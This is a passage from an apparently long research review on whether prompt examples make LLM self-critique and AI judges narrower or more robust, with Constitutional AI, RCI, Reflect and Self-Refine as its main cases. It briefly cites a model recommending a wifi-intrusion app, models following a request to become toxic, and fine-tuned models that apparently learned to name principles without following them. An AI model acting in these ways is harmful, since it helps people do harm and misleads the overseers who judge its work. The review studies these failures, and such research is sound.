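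The models in the 2023 paper see the instruction before they start to answer, so they have no earlier answer to criticise or correct, despite the paper's title. If i is the added sentence, the procedure is just y₀ = M(x, i). The experiments are good evidence that a large model can apply a general standard without examples while it writes. They did not test the separate task of finding where a finished answer breaks that standard. Kim and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as one of three showing that language models can find errors in their own output.

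The order can matter in practice. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeated a general instruction over several rounds, first beside the question and then below the model's previous answers. On multiple-choice tests, scores typically stopped improving after the first round, so later requests to correct a finished answer added little or nothing. On open-ended writing, scores kept improving for several rounds.

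Asking for a revision only after the model has answered can also work. In *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) had six small models finish sentences that tend to draw out toxic text, then revise their answers to be "clear, respectful, and non-toxic". The models saw no examples and wrote no critique, as in implicit RCI. Toxicity fell in all six, mostly in the first revision. Qwen2.5-7B's average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.573 to 0.191 after one revision and to 0.154 after four.

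This result is better than RCI's on arithmetic without an answer key, but the task is easier. The request describes the desired text, so the model doesn't have to decide whether its first version had a fault. The model also follows the opposite request. When Lee and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to make harmless completions toxic, the toxicity score rose from 0.017 to 0.778.

### The wifi prompt without its examples

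Constitutional AI's request about the neighbour's wifi can lose its examples and its list of harms separately:

| Part of the prompt | Original | Examples removed | List of harms removed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the user's question | Five exemplars | Nothing | Nothing |
| Conversation | The wifi question and the answer recommending an app | Same | Same |
| Critique request | Point out how the answer is harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal | Same | "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." |
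| Revision request | Rewrite the answer without any content of those kinds | Same | "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer." |

Bai and colleagues report results only for the original prompt, so we can only guess what the other two would produce. Without the examples, the prompt is zero-shot but still specific. The model might again write a critique where it should write a revision, the problem the examples were meant to solve. It would also have no indication that it may leave a good answer unchanged. But the request still lists illegality, so the model could easily make the same objection to breaking into someone's network.

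If the list is removed too, nothing in the prompt indicates that the critique should be about harm. The model that recommended the app had human-feedback training only in being helpful, so it might well criticize its answer for giving too little detail about how to install the app. It might also point out that the app doesn't exist, since the researchers made it up. Both criticisms would be fair, and a revision that acted on them would be more useful to the person trying to break in.

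Asking the model to find ways in which the answer is harmful, without giving it a list or examples, would avoid most of this. Only the word "harmful" would identify the kind of fault, and the model would have to supply the rest from what it had already learned about harm.

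## Why might removing the examples make self-critique more robust and general?

Self-critique could work better without examples, partly because an example in the prompt shows the model one kind of fault, and the model may then look for that kind and miss others. Critiques are more robust if they change less when someone rewords the prompt or chooses different examples, and more general if they catch faults that the prompt's author didn't foresee.

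Nobody seems to have proposed this hypothesis for self-critique. Brown and colleagues saw potential for robustness in zero-shot prompting in general. Kim and colleagues believed they were the first to show that a request as vague as "Find problems with this plan" could improve a model's reasoning, but they did not argue that examples would have made the critiques narrower or less reliable. Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* asks a related question, whether a model can learn ethical behaviour from just one principle.

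The closest published argument is about reasoning. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" before each answer, using the same prompt for arithmetic, symbolic puzzles and questions about dates. With no hand-written examples for any of the tasks, the models did much better than when they answered directly. Kojima and colleagues thought simple prompts might bring out broad abilities, and that researchers should explore those abilities before writing examples.

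That is a reason to try an instruction first, but it doesn't imply that examples do harm. An instruction can work on many tasks and still do slightly worse than examples on most of them. When Kim and colleagues compared the phrase with worked solutions on five arithmetic tests, the worked solutions scored 2.0 to 5.5 points higher on four, and the phrase scored 2.0 points higher on the fifth, GSM8K.

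The case for removing examples from self-critique therefore has to rely on general research into few-shot prompting. Much of that research uses tasks with one-word answers, which are easy to score but quite unlike a written critique.

### The choice and order of examples

Few-shot results can depend heavily on details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the examples. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 four film reviews marked positive or negative and asked it to classify new ones. They tried ten sets of reviews, each in all 24 possible orders. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%. Using as many as 16 examples did not reliably help.

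This is partly because the model tended to repeat the answers in its examples, especially the last ones. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. When it sorted texts into 14 topics, giving it one example instead of none lowered its accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%. Zhao and colleagues traced such drops to the model repeating the single example's answer.

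Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that good orders for the examples did not carry over between models, so a developer who changes models may have to search for a good order again. One order scored 88.7% on a version of GPT-2 and 51.6% on a smaller version. The orders' rankings on two sizes of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05.

Larger models' accuracy varied less on some tasks. On film reviews, the standard deviation of GPT-3's accuracy was 10.7 points for the small version and 0.6 for the largest. But the largest version still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points when telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

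These models are very old, and none had the instruction training that self-critique usually relies on. More recent work suggests the problem persists. *Order Matters* (2025) separately measured the effects of choosing and ordering examples, and still found it hard to identify orders that work well everywhere. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used one model to answer questions about videos and another to mark the answers. Measured accuracy ranged from 53% to 71% depending on which single example was in the prompt. Both models were fairly small and dated from 2024, so the effect may be weaker in the best current models.

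If critiques behave like these classifications, the mix of exemplars would affect how often a model finds fault. Constitutional AI's prompt might also produce a more lenient critic if its two approving exemplars came last instead of first, even though the standard was the same.

Removing the exemplars would remove this source of variation, but zero-shot results vary too. Zhao and colleagues found that the format of the prompt affected accuracy even with the same examples in the same order. With no examples, the model chose the topic "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the test contained equal numbers of each. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) reports a similar problem in zero-shot self-critique, where harm scores for one model, Gemma-2, rose when the researchers put a general description of its role at the start of the user's message. How much the wording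 of a critique instruction matters is a separate question.

*CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), a test of how well models analyse physics data, includes examples to make scores depend less on an evaluator's skill at writing prompts. But the examples also made results depend on the prompt in a new way, because models repeated the examples' answers instead of working out their own. The benchmark therefore had to use examples whose answers did not overlap with those of the questions.

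One can also keep the examples and correct for the bias. Zhao and colleagues replaced the new review with "N/A", which should have made the two answers equally likely, but with one prompt the model gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. Adjusting the probabilities to cancel this kind of bias raised accuracy by up to 30 points. This is harder for self-critique, because the model writes a paragraph of criticism rather than choosing from a short list of answers whose probabilities one could adjust.

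### What the author passes on

Exemplars also reflect the judgement of whoever wrote them. Someone who thinks of harm mainly as crime will probably write exemplars about arson and theft, and may not notice that none involves bad medical advice. The balance of verdicts in the exemplars can also matter. Ahmad and colleagues found that when three of four examples showed an acceptable answer, their marking model's acceptance rate was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than people's. An equal skew towards rejection had no such effect.

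Mistakes in the exemplars may do less damage than one would expect. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested 12 models on classification and multiple-choice questions, with 16 examples in each prompt. When they replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, performance fell by only 0 to 5 points. The examples helped mainly by showing the possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the format. This is consistent with Constitutional AI, where a slip in the arson exemplar did no obvious damage.

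The choice of cases mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the texts in the examples with unrelated sentences, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups they tried. In one, it was worse than with no examples. If the same is true of critiques, an author's errors of judgement about a case may matter less than which cases the author includes. Concerns about blind spots would remain, because blind spots come mostly from what the author left out.

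### How examples could narrow a critique

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offers a mechanism for this narrowing. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from the prompt. On their account, a model trained to predict text has to infer what kind of document the text comes from, and it does the same with a prompt. The words "Marie Curie was" could continue with her nationality or her profession. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", nationality is much more likely.

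Applied to self-critique, this means that the model's output is a weighted average over the tasks that the prompt might be asking for. If t is a possible task and c a critique, then:

P(c | prompt) = Σ P(c | t, prompt) × P(t | prompt), summed over the tasks t

Exemplars affect the second factor, the weight of each task. By Bayes' rule, an exemplar that is three times as likely under one task as under another triples the odds of the first task relative to the second.

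Suppose, as an invented example, that a model without exemplars is equally likely to read a critique prompt as "flag overt harm" or "flag any serious flaw". Under the first reading, it flags 95% of overtly harmful answers and 20% of subtly harmful ones. Under the second, it flags 75% and 80%. On average, it flags 85% of overtly harmful answers and 50% of subtly harmful ones.

The prompt's author then adds three exemplars about obvious crimes, each three times as likely under "flag overt harm". The odds become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, which gives that task a weight of 27/28. The detection rates are now:

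- overt harm: (27/28 × 0.95) + (1/28 × 0.75) ≈ 0.94
- subtle harm: (27/28 × 0.20) + (1/28 × 0.80) ≈ 0.22

The exemplars have made the model somewhat better at finding overt harm, the kind they contain, and much worse at finding the other kind. They could still be worth including, because with these numbers they increase the total number of faults found whenever more than three-quarters of the faults are overt. That may well have been true of Constitutional AI's provocative prompts.

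A more careful author could also choose different exemplars. Suppose that an exemplar about subtle harm is three times as likely under "flag any serious flaw". The same calculation then gives:

| Exemplars in the prompt | Odds of "flag overt harm" to "flag any serious flaw" | Overt harm detected | Subtle harm detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Three overt | 27 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
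| Two overt, one subtle | 3 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| One overt, two subtle | 1 to 3 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

In the last row, the model finds more subtle harm with exemplars than without them. Exemplars narrow the critique only if they are more typical of a narrow task than of the intended one. The calculation treats an instruction the same way, so a sentence that was 27 times as likely under "flag any serious flaw" as under the narrow task would exactly cancel the three exemplars about crimes.

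Some researchers already choose examples for variety. *CritICL* (2026) describes a method that gives a model critiques of wrong answers to maths problems, favouring critiques that cover types of mistake not yet in the prompt. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) hand-picked examples for their AI labeller to cover a range of topics, though the examples helped only on certain tasks. But whoever writes the examples can deliberately cover only the types of fault they have thought of.

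Human annotators for *CriticEval* (2024), a test of how well models write critiques, drew the same distinction between overt and subtle harm, listing explicit discrimination as an obvious error and implicit bias as a subtle one. But the illustration uses made-up detection rates and ignores false alarms. A critic that flagged every answer would score 1.00 in both columns and still be useless. The calculation also can't explain why order matters, since multiplying the same numbers in a different order gives the same result.

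### Does the theory favour leaving examples out?

Xie and colleagues mostly give reasons to include examples. They proved that an idealised model's predictions approach the best possible ones as the number of examples grows. The proof requires each example to carry more information about the task than is lost by joining unrelated examples, which produces text unlike anything in the training data. It also assumes that the examples come from the task the model has to perform. An author who wants the model to flag any serious flaw, but writes examples only about obvious crimes, breaks that assumption. More examples of the same kind would then push the model's predictions further towards the wrong task.

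Xie and colleagues also ran experiments on small models trained with artificial text, and some of the results favoured zero-shot prompting. Reordering four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. In some settings, a few examples were worse than none, and accuracy recovered only as more were added. They suspected that the unnatural structure of the prompt was a distraction. Examples can also lower a critic's score. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), one small model judging reasoning about audio scored 34.5 with examples and 43.5 without them.

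Researchers still dispute whether large language models perform Bayesian inference. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, covers several later papers that extend the Bayesian account, but *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which Bayesian learning requires when the order of the data carries no information. Roughly, the property means that a model's forecasts should not drift, on average, when it adds its own predictions to the data. The argument about narrowing can hold despite this objection, because it requires only the weaker claim that examples push a model towards tasks that resemble them, whether or not the size of the push obeys Bayes' rule.

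### Moving to a new domain

Examples about arson are unlikely to help much with a critique of a contract or a proof. The drop that Min and colleagues found with unrelated texts suggests that they could even make the critique worse, so a developer might have to write a new set for every domain. A short critique instruction is much easier to adapt, because changing the standard takes only a few words. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* uses no examples, just one sentence asking the model to identify whether an answer is harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal.

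Good instructions also take work. *MAC* (2026), which describes a way to generate constitutions automatically, points out that experts normally have to write rules, test them and revise them where they fail. Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026), in *Statutory AI*, show how much of this work can remain without examples. Their critique prompt contains no examples, but it includes articles of the French Penal Code that they selected by hand for five themes and translated into English. They also added a request for empathy to the revision instruction because the early answers were overly strict and "almost rude". The method can't handle prompts outside the five themes because it has no articles for them.

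Delage and colleagues found fewer harmful answers after this procedure than after Constitutional AI's critique and revision loop with its original examples. But they also changed the principles, the instructions and the number of rounds, so we can't tell from this result whether leaving out the examples helped.

RCI's instruction to find problems transfers between domains without rewriting, but only because it contains almost no guidance about any of them. The zero-shot instruction that worked best on Blocksworld was specific to that puzzle. A developer who wants a critic that works in every domain may have to give it less guidance about each kind of fault.

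### Standards that are easier to show than to state

Besides setting the format, exemplars can show how serious a fault must be before it deserves criticism. A critique instruction can set this threshold too. The one in *Statutory AI* sets it very low with the question of whether an answer could lead to a breach of the law "even minimally". A moderate threshold is harder to describe, and two exemplars, one on each side of it, might be clearer than a paragraph of explanation.

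Some standards are hard to put into words, though the one in Constitutional AI's arson exemplar, that a warning should not come as an afterthought, is easy to state once someone has noticed it. People can often recognise a bad answer before they can state the rule it breaks, and they can still pass on that judgement through an exemplar. A critic that learned the standard this way could apply it to cases that no written rule covered, so the exemplars would make its critiques more general.

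This depends on the model learning the standard from the exemplar, and the evidence for that is mixed. If models mainly take the format and the kind of text from examples, as Min and colleagues found, they may imitate the tone of the arson critique without learning the standard it applies. The artificial models that Xie and colleagues trained also failed when the examples came from tasks absent from their training data. This suggests that exemplars can prompt a model to use a standard it has already learned, but a handful may not teach it a new one. Classification tasks and tiny models are a weak guide here, though, because a written critique, unlike a one-word label, gives reasons.

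### Examples in the training data

Another objection is that zero-shot self-critique still depends on human examples, which have only moved from the prompt to the training data. Instruction tuning supplies many of these examples, and Kim and colleagues found that models without it struggled with the computer tasks in their study.

Some critic models have learned from example critiques. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries through behavioural cloning (imitating demonstrations). *DeepCritic* (2025) describes a maths critic whose training data came from a larger model. That model wrote the final version of each critique from a prompt with two hand-written examples. Even if a user prompts the finished critic without examples, one or two people's idea of a good critique will still have shaped its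 training.

The move could still make critiques more robust. A large training set usually combines the work of many people, so the quirks of one example should matter less than in a prompt with five. Lu and colleagues note that when models are trained on labelled examples, their accuracy typically has a standard deviation of less than 1% across runs with different starting weights, far below the variation they saw from reordering the examples in a prompt. This comparison is only suggestive, because the training runs differed in their starting weights rather than their examples.

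Removing the examples can also make bias harder to find and correct. A developer can read five examples in a prompt, notice that they are all about crime, and quickly replace two of them. If the same bias is in the training data, the developer may have no way to see it, and correcting it could mean training the model again.

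## What happened when researchers added or removed examples?

The effect of examples is easiest to measure when a model acts as a judge, because researchers can compare its choice or grade with a person's, whereas a written critique has no correct answer to check it against. Judging also matters because the second stage of Constitutional AI relies on an AI labeller to compare pairs of answers.

### Choosing the better of two answers

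In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 as an AI labeller and measured how often it preferred the same answer as people did. It chose between pairs of Reddit post summaries, helpful replies and harmless replies, with both kinds of reply taken from Anthropic's human preference data. PaLM 2 is long out of date, but the experiment is still useful because it varied the prompt's examples and its instruction separately.

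The base instruction did little more than ask which answer was better, while the detailed one resembled the guidelines that human raters receive. The labeller saw each pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers averaged its probabilities. This should cancel most of any habit of choosing the first or second answer, including a habit copied from the exemplars. The labeller agreed with people on these percentages of pairs:

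| Instruction | Exemplars | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Base | 1 | 76.0 | 67.1 | 71.7 |
| Base | 2 | 75.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Base, chain of thought | 0 | 77.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Detailed | 0 | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed | 1 | 76.2 | 67.6 | 71.5 |
| Detailed | 2 | 76.3 | 67.3 | 71.6 |
| Detailed | 8 | 69.8 | – | – |
| Detailed, chain of thought | 0 | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
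| Detailed, chain of thought | 1 | 77.4 | 67.4 | 69.9 |
| Detailed, chain of thought | 2 | 76.8 | 67.4 | 69.2 |

Most of these differences are small, so it helps to know how large a difference chance could produce. Each task had 3,000 to 4,000 pairs. If a labeller agrees with people on a share p of n pairs, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.8 percentage points here. Two scores from separate sets of pairs would have to differ by about 2 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. But the labeller judged the same pairs with every prompt, so a smaller difference can be enough. For example, if adding exemplars changed whether the labeller agreed with people on one pair in ten, the threshold would be about 1 point.

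With the base instruction, adding two exemplars lowered agreement on summaries by a negligible 0.4 points and on helpfulness by a borderline 1.0 points. It raised agreement on harmlessness by 2.7 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Constitutional AI also focuses on harmlessness, and exemplars helped in its small test on judging conversations too.

Exemplars improved the harmlessness score less when the rest of the prompt gave more guidance. The gain was 1.5 points with the detailed instruction, and when the labeller also wrote out its reasoning, two exemplars lowered the score by 0.9 points. Perhaps exemplars, longer instructions and written reasoning can all supply the same missing information, so a labeller that has one gains little from another. Here, that information could be a convention of favouring evasive answers. Anthropic's older labels probably followed this convention,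 which a labeller would hardly guess from the word "harmless" but could learn from two exemplars. This is speculative, though, and a drop of 0.9 points could easily be chance.

Lee and colleagues suggest that PaLM 2 could already do the other two tasks well enough that exemplars would be unhelpful or even distracting. To check that they hadn't chosen a bad exemplar for the summaries, they drew ten at random and tested each alone. The best reached 76.1%, the same as with no exemplar.

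With eight exemplars, agreement on summaries fell from 77.4% to 69.8%. Every prompt fit within the model's input limit, so truncated prompts can't explain the drop. But this is one score from one task, and a different set of eight might have done better.

### How exemplars change a judge's mistakes

Two judges can agree with people equally often and still make different mistakes. Ahmad and colleagues, whose study of November 2026 found that mostly approving examples made a judge too lenient, also counted its errors in each direction. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, had to decide whether an answer about a video matched the correct one. The researchers took 200 answers from each of two datasets, kept them fixed, and changed only the four exemplars in the judge's prompt:

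| Verdicts in the exemplars | NExT-QA: accepted | Wrongly accepted / rejected | MSVD-QA: accepted | Wrongly accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accept, 3 reject | 58.0% | 33 / 30 | 64.0% | 31 / 30 |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (first set) | 55.5% | 40 / 42 | 61.5% | 35 / 39 |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (second set) | 55.0% | 33 / 36 | 66.0% | 32 / 27 |
| 3 accept, 1 reject | 86.0% | 66 / 7 | 83.0% | 52 / 13 |
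| Human raters | 56.5% | – | 63.5% | – |

The mostly approving exemplars changed the direction of the judge's errors much more than their number. With them, the judge accepted far too many answers, but it made 73 mistakes on NExT-QA, compared with 63, 82 and 69 with the other three sets of exemplars. On MSVD-QA it made 65, compared with 61, 74 and 59. With balanced exemplars, the judge's acceptance rate was right because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancelled out, but it still misjudged 30% to 41% of the answers.

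If a critic wrongly accepts an answer, the user receives it with its faults, whereas a wrong rejection leads to an unnecessary revision. Adding approving exemplars to stop a critic from reporting faults that don't exist could make it miss real ones. It is uncertain how far this applies to other critics, because the evidence for leniency comes from one set of exemplars, which also had a different mix of question types from the other sets.

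The same study shows that testing only one set of exemplars can be misleading, because it can't separate the effect of having exemplars from the effect of having those particular ones. On NExT-QA, the first single exemplar the researchers drew raised measured accuracy by 16.1 points over the zero-shot prompt, but the average gain over five draws was 5.9 points, which was not statistically significant. On MSVD-QA, measured accuracy fell by an average of 3.4 points. These exemplars also went to the model that wrote the answers, so the figures mix effects on writing with effects on judging.

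### Grading maths tasks and school texts

In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini and an AI tool for maths education called Coteach to sort 12 maths tasks by how much thinking they demand. When the researchers added two examples for each of four categories, Gemini's score rose from 7 correct to 8 and Coteach's from 6 to 9.

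The researchers conclude that better prompts can have larger and more reliable effects than newer models, but 12 tasks are too few to support this. Across the two tools, five verdicts went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong. If the exemplars had made no difference and each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Coteach had also scored 9 without any exemplars seven weeks earlier. When the researchers added the exemplars, they also changed the grading guide's file format.

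The examples did not help with the hardest category, tasks for which students have no standard procedure to follow. On these tasks, the two tools together got three of six verdicts right without examples and two of six with them. To recognise such a task, a model has to notice that a procedure is missing, and a critic has a similar problem when the fault is something the answer leaves out.

In *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, Thieffry and Martinc (2026) asked five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) to grade the reading level of about 2,200 texts in English and Slovenian. With no examples in the prompt, the rank correlation between the models' grades and the correct ones was 0.603, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Adding one example for each grade, or 3 to 13 texts depending on the dataset, raised the correlation to 0.646. Further examples added almost nothing.

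The prompts also defined each grade in words, and every model did worse when Thieffry and Martinc removed these definitions. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation fell from 0.598 to 0.465, a bigger change than the exemplars made on average.

Examples also helped less when the models reasoned before grading. The first example added 0.080 to the correlation when a model gave its grade directly, but only 0.016 when it used its built-in reasoning. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' results on harmlessness, where the gain from examples disappeared once the labeller wrote out its reasoning.

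### Do reasoning models need examples?

Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before every answer, usually by rewarding correct solutions to maths and coding problems. Few-shot prompting seems to work less well with these models. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on an influential early reasoning model, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek wrote that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance". It advised users to describe the problem and the output format without examples, but gave no figures to support this.

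In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested how adding examples affected five models on AIME 2025, a maths competition for American school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Accuracy fell in every case, even though the examples contained R1's full reasoning on problems that software had selected for their similarity to the question. On AIME, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, one example lowered it by 1% to 5%, and three by 4% to 8%.

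Wang and colleagues propose two causes: models copy steps from a problem that only looks similar, and they fail to work out which part of the method carries over. In one case, the question was about choosing chairs so that no chosen chair had chosen chairs on both sides. The example dealt with forbidden pairs of neighbours. The model then ruled out any two adjacent chairs, which is much stricter than the question required.

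Their illustration of copying is less convincing. The exemplar split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums of about 18, and the model used equal sums of 18 in a question about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. Wang and colleagues treat this as a mistake, but the step is correct even if the model copied it. The digits add up to 36, and a number is divisible by 11 only if its two alternating sums differ by a multiple of 11. The difference must be even because the total is even, and it can't be 22 because four different digits can't add up to 7. Both sums must therefore be 18.

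Exemplars did help when the models used them differently. Wang and colleagues had a model compare the exemplar with the question and write down which strategies might apply, in effect turning the exemplar into an instruction. The model then solved the question without seeing the exemplar's reasoning. GPT-4.1 scored 48.0% on AIME 2025 this way, compared with 34.0% when it answered directly.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* that examples usually improved reasoning models' maths scores. In the most striking case, five examples raised a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 from 10.0% to 43.3% on AIME 2024. But the starting score of 10.0% is suspiciously low. An 8-billion-parameter model in the same series scored 36.7% without examples, and R1 itself scores 79.8%.

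Without examples, the larger model interrupted its output with remarks such as "Wait" about 414 times per question. With them, the average was below three, so the examples may have kept the model from getting stuck in a loop. The 8-billion-parameter model, which started from a more plausible score, fell to 23.3% when given the examples.

In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), reasoning models did better with worked examples in the prompt than ordinary models of similar size. Both kinds of model had examples, so this result doesn't settle the disagreement. On balance, the evidence suggests that examples are a poor default for a reasoning model that already works properly, at least in maths and science.

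The same might hold for critique, though that is not certain. The sample critiques in Constitutional AI are only a few sentences long, and a reasoning model that imitated them might examine an answer less thoroughly than it would without them.

Correct exemplars can also lower the accuracy of ordinary models. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) showed this with film reviews in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*. They started with prompts of 32 exemplars and replaced some with reviews that used negation, such as "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", correctly labelled as negative. As they replaced more exemplars, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, in some cases below the zero-shot score. Similar changes to exemplars in logic and maths problems also lowered accuracy, especially for smaller models and harder tasks.

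Qiu and colleagues separate an exemplar's correctness from its usefulness. Write D for all the exemplars in a prompt. The usefulness of exemplar i is then:

U(i) = error rate without i − error rate with all of D

Adding a correct example can make a model perform worse if the example resembles a different kind of case from those it will be given. This fits the idea that models use examples to infer which task to perform.

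### Several critique examples or just one

Self-Refine, the method of Madaan and colleagues, uses examples in both the critique step and the revision step. The critique examples have to be actionable, meaning that they identify something specific to change. Bell and colleagues tried its prompts on new constitutions in January 2026 and found that they didn't transfer well. The model sometimes judged answers on qualities like helpfulness and harmlessness, which its training had probably emphasised, instead of on the constitution's principles. The method performed well after Bell and colleagues rewrote the instructions and the examples, but because they changed both, we can't tell which had caused the problem.

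Reflect, their own method, needs no such rewriting. In the earlier notation, with C for the constitution, its steps are:

- first answer: y₀ = M(C, x)
- scores: s = M(p_eval, C, x, y₀), with a score from 1 to 5 for each principle
- critique and revision: (c, y₁) = M(p_critique, C, x, y₀, s), but only if the lowest score is below 3

In one example, a user asks where to buy a gun to protect their family. The first answer lists licensed dealers, sporting goods stores and gun shows, and advises the user to check local rules. The model gives this answer 2 out of 5 for considering different cultural perspectives, and 3 or 4 for the other principles. In its critique, the model notes that attitudes to gun ownership vary between countries and communities, and the revised answer adds a paragraph about this.

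The threshold of 3 lets the model leave a good answer unchanged. Constitutional AI used two examples for this purpose, and RCI had nothing equivalent. The threshold doesn't prevent all needless revisions, because the models still tended to report violations that a separate judge did not find.

When an answer needs revision, the critique prompt includes one example, in which an explanation of sleep is revised to mention a hibernating bear. The prompt instructs the model to learn the format and reasoning process from this example, and warns it that the real case will involve different principles. The example also demonstrates a particular kind of repair, inserting a mention of whatever the principle asks for.

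Several of the printed revisions do this. When a parent asks how to motivate a child to do chores, the revised answer brings in the Great Depression and the Underground Railroad because one principle calls for American history. In a reply about online harassment, a principle about gentle humour leads to a joke about a dinner guest who insists on juggling knives. The models might well have done this without the bear, since such principles are hard to satisfy in any other way.

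Bell and colleagues chose unusual principles on purpose, to test demands that the models had not learned in training. They used one constitution with 12 principles and another with 10, each with 500 prompts. A larger model, GPT-4.1, then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on every principle, and the researchers counted a 1 or 2 as a violation. The average violation rates were:

| Constitution | Model | First answer (%) | After Reflect (%) |
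|---|---|---|---|
| 12 principles | GPT-4.1-mini | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| 12 principles | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3 | 13.3 |
| 12 principles | Mistral 7B | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| 10 principles | GPT-4.1-mini | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 principles | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 16.9 | 6.0 |
| 10 principles | Mistral 7B | 13.8 | 7.7 |

The models already had the constitution when they wrote their first answers, so the improvement comes from the second pass and not from the principles alone. Bell and colleagues did not test a version that revised without written critiques, so the critiques may not have been necessary.

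The judge seems reasonably reliable. Its verdicts matched those of human raters on 89% of violations for one constitution and 81% for the other, slightly more often than the raters agreed with each other. Its prompt also contains a scored example, in which 9 of 12 principles get a 1 or 2, but Ahmad and colleagues' evidence suggests that a skew towards rejection is safer than one towards acceptance. Still, Bell and colleagues think the judge probably favours answers that mention each principle explicitly. If so, a revision that mentions the Great Depression would score well whether or not it helped the parent.

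Bell and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1-mini on 1,664 of Reflect's revisions and then tested it without a constitution in the prompt. Its average score on the 12 principles rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5, close to the 4.65 that the original model reached with the full Reflect procedure. Training the model on pairs, so that it would prefer the revision to the first answer, raised the score only to 1.70.

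Using the trained models inside Reflect could make the results worse. Bell and colleagues suspect that these models had learned to name the principles without properly following them, and that their self-evaluation accepted such answers.

### Reflect and few-shot Self-Refine compared

Bell and colleagues also compared Reflect with their adapted version of Self-Refine, which uses several exemplars written for each constitution. They ran both on GPT-4.1-mini, with the 12 unusual principles and with a simple constitution that asks for honest, helpful and harmless answers:

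| Constitution | Method | Average tokens | Violations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 principles | First answer only | 742 | 7.72 |
| 12 principles | Reflect | 3,717 | 3.45 |
| 12 principles | Adapted Self-Refine, one round | 7,277 | 1.84 |
| 12 principles | Adapted Self-Refine, full | 20,744 | 1.40 |
| Honest, helpful, harmless | First answer only | 159 | 0.27 |
| Honest, helpful, harmless | Reflect | 591 | 0.20 |
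| Honest, helpful, harmless | Adapted Self-Refine, one round | 4,502 | 0.60 |
| Honest, helpful, harmless | Adapted Self-Refine, full | 9,267 | 0.53 |

They say Reflect performs similarly with two to five times fewer tokens. By their own figures, adapted Self-Refine used about 2 to 16 times as many tokens as Reflect, so the saving could be larger than they say. But "similar" overstates Reflect's performance on the 12 principles. After one round, the few-shot method had about half as many violations as Reflect, whose rate has a margin of error of only about half a point.

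On the simple constitution, the few-shot method, adapted Self-Refine, had more violations than either Reflect or the first answers. If this test also used 500 prompts, there were 1,500 ratings, and the percentages correspond to 3 violations for Reflect, 4 for the first answers, and 8 or 9 for adapted Self-Refine. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Reflect also has an exemplar, so the comparison is between one general exemplar and several tailored ones. It therefore can't establish that exemplars help when the standards are unfamiliar and do nothing when the model already knows them.

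The scoring also differs. The adapted Self-Refine prompt has the model rate the answer on each principle from 0 to 3, with a written description of every level. It also includes an instruction to be rigorous and a warning that most good answers deserve 24 to 32 points out of 36. Reflect has the model rate only how far the answer agrees with each principle. Stricter scoring could easily send more answers back for revision, with or without exemplars. The few-shot method also produces its critique and revision in separate steps, whereas Reflect produces both at once.

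Bell and colleagues do not report the obvious next experiment for Reflect, which is to delete the sleep exemplar from the prompt and run the same 500 questions again. Bai and colleagues did not report a comparable run for Constitutional AI either.

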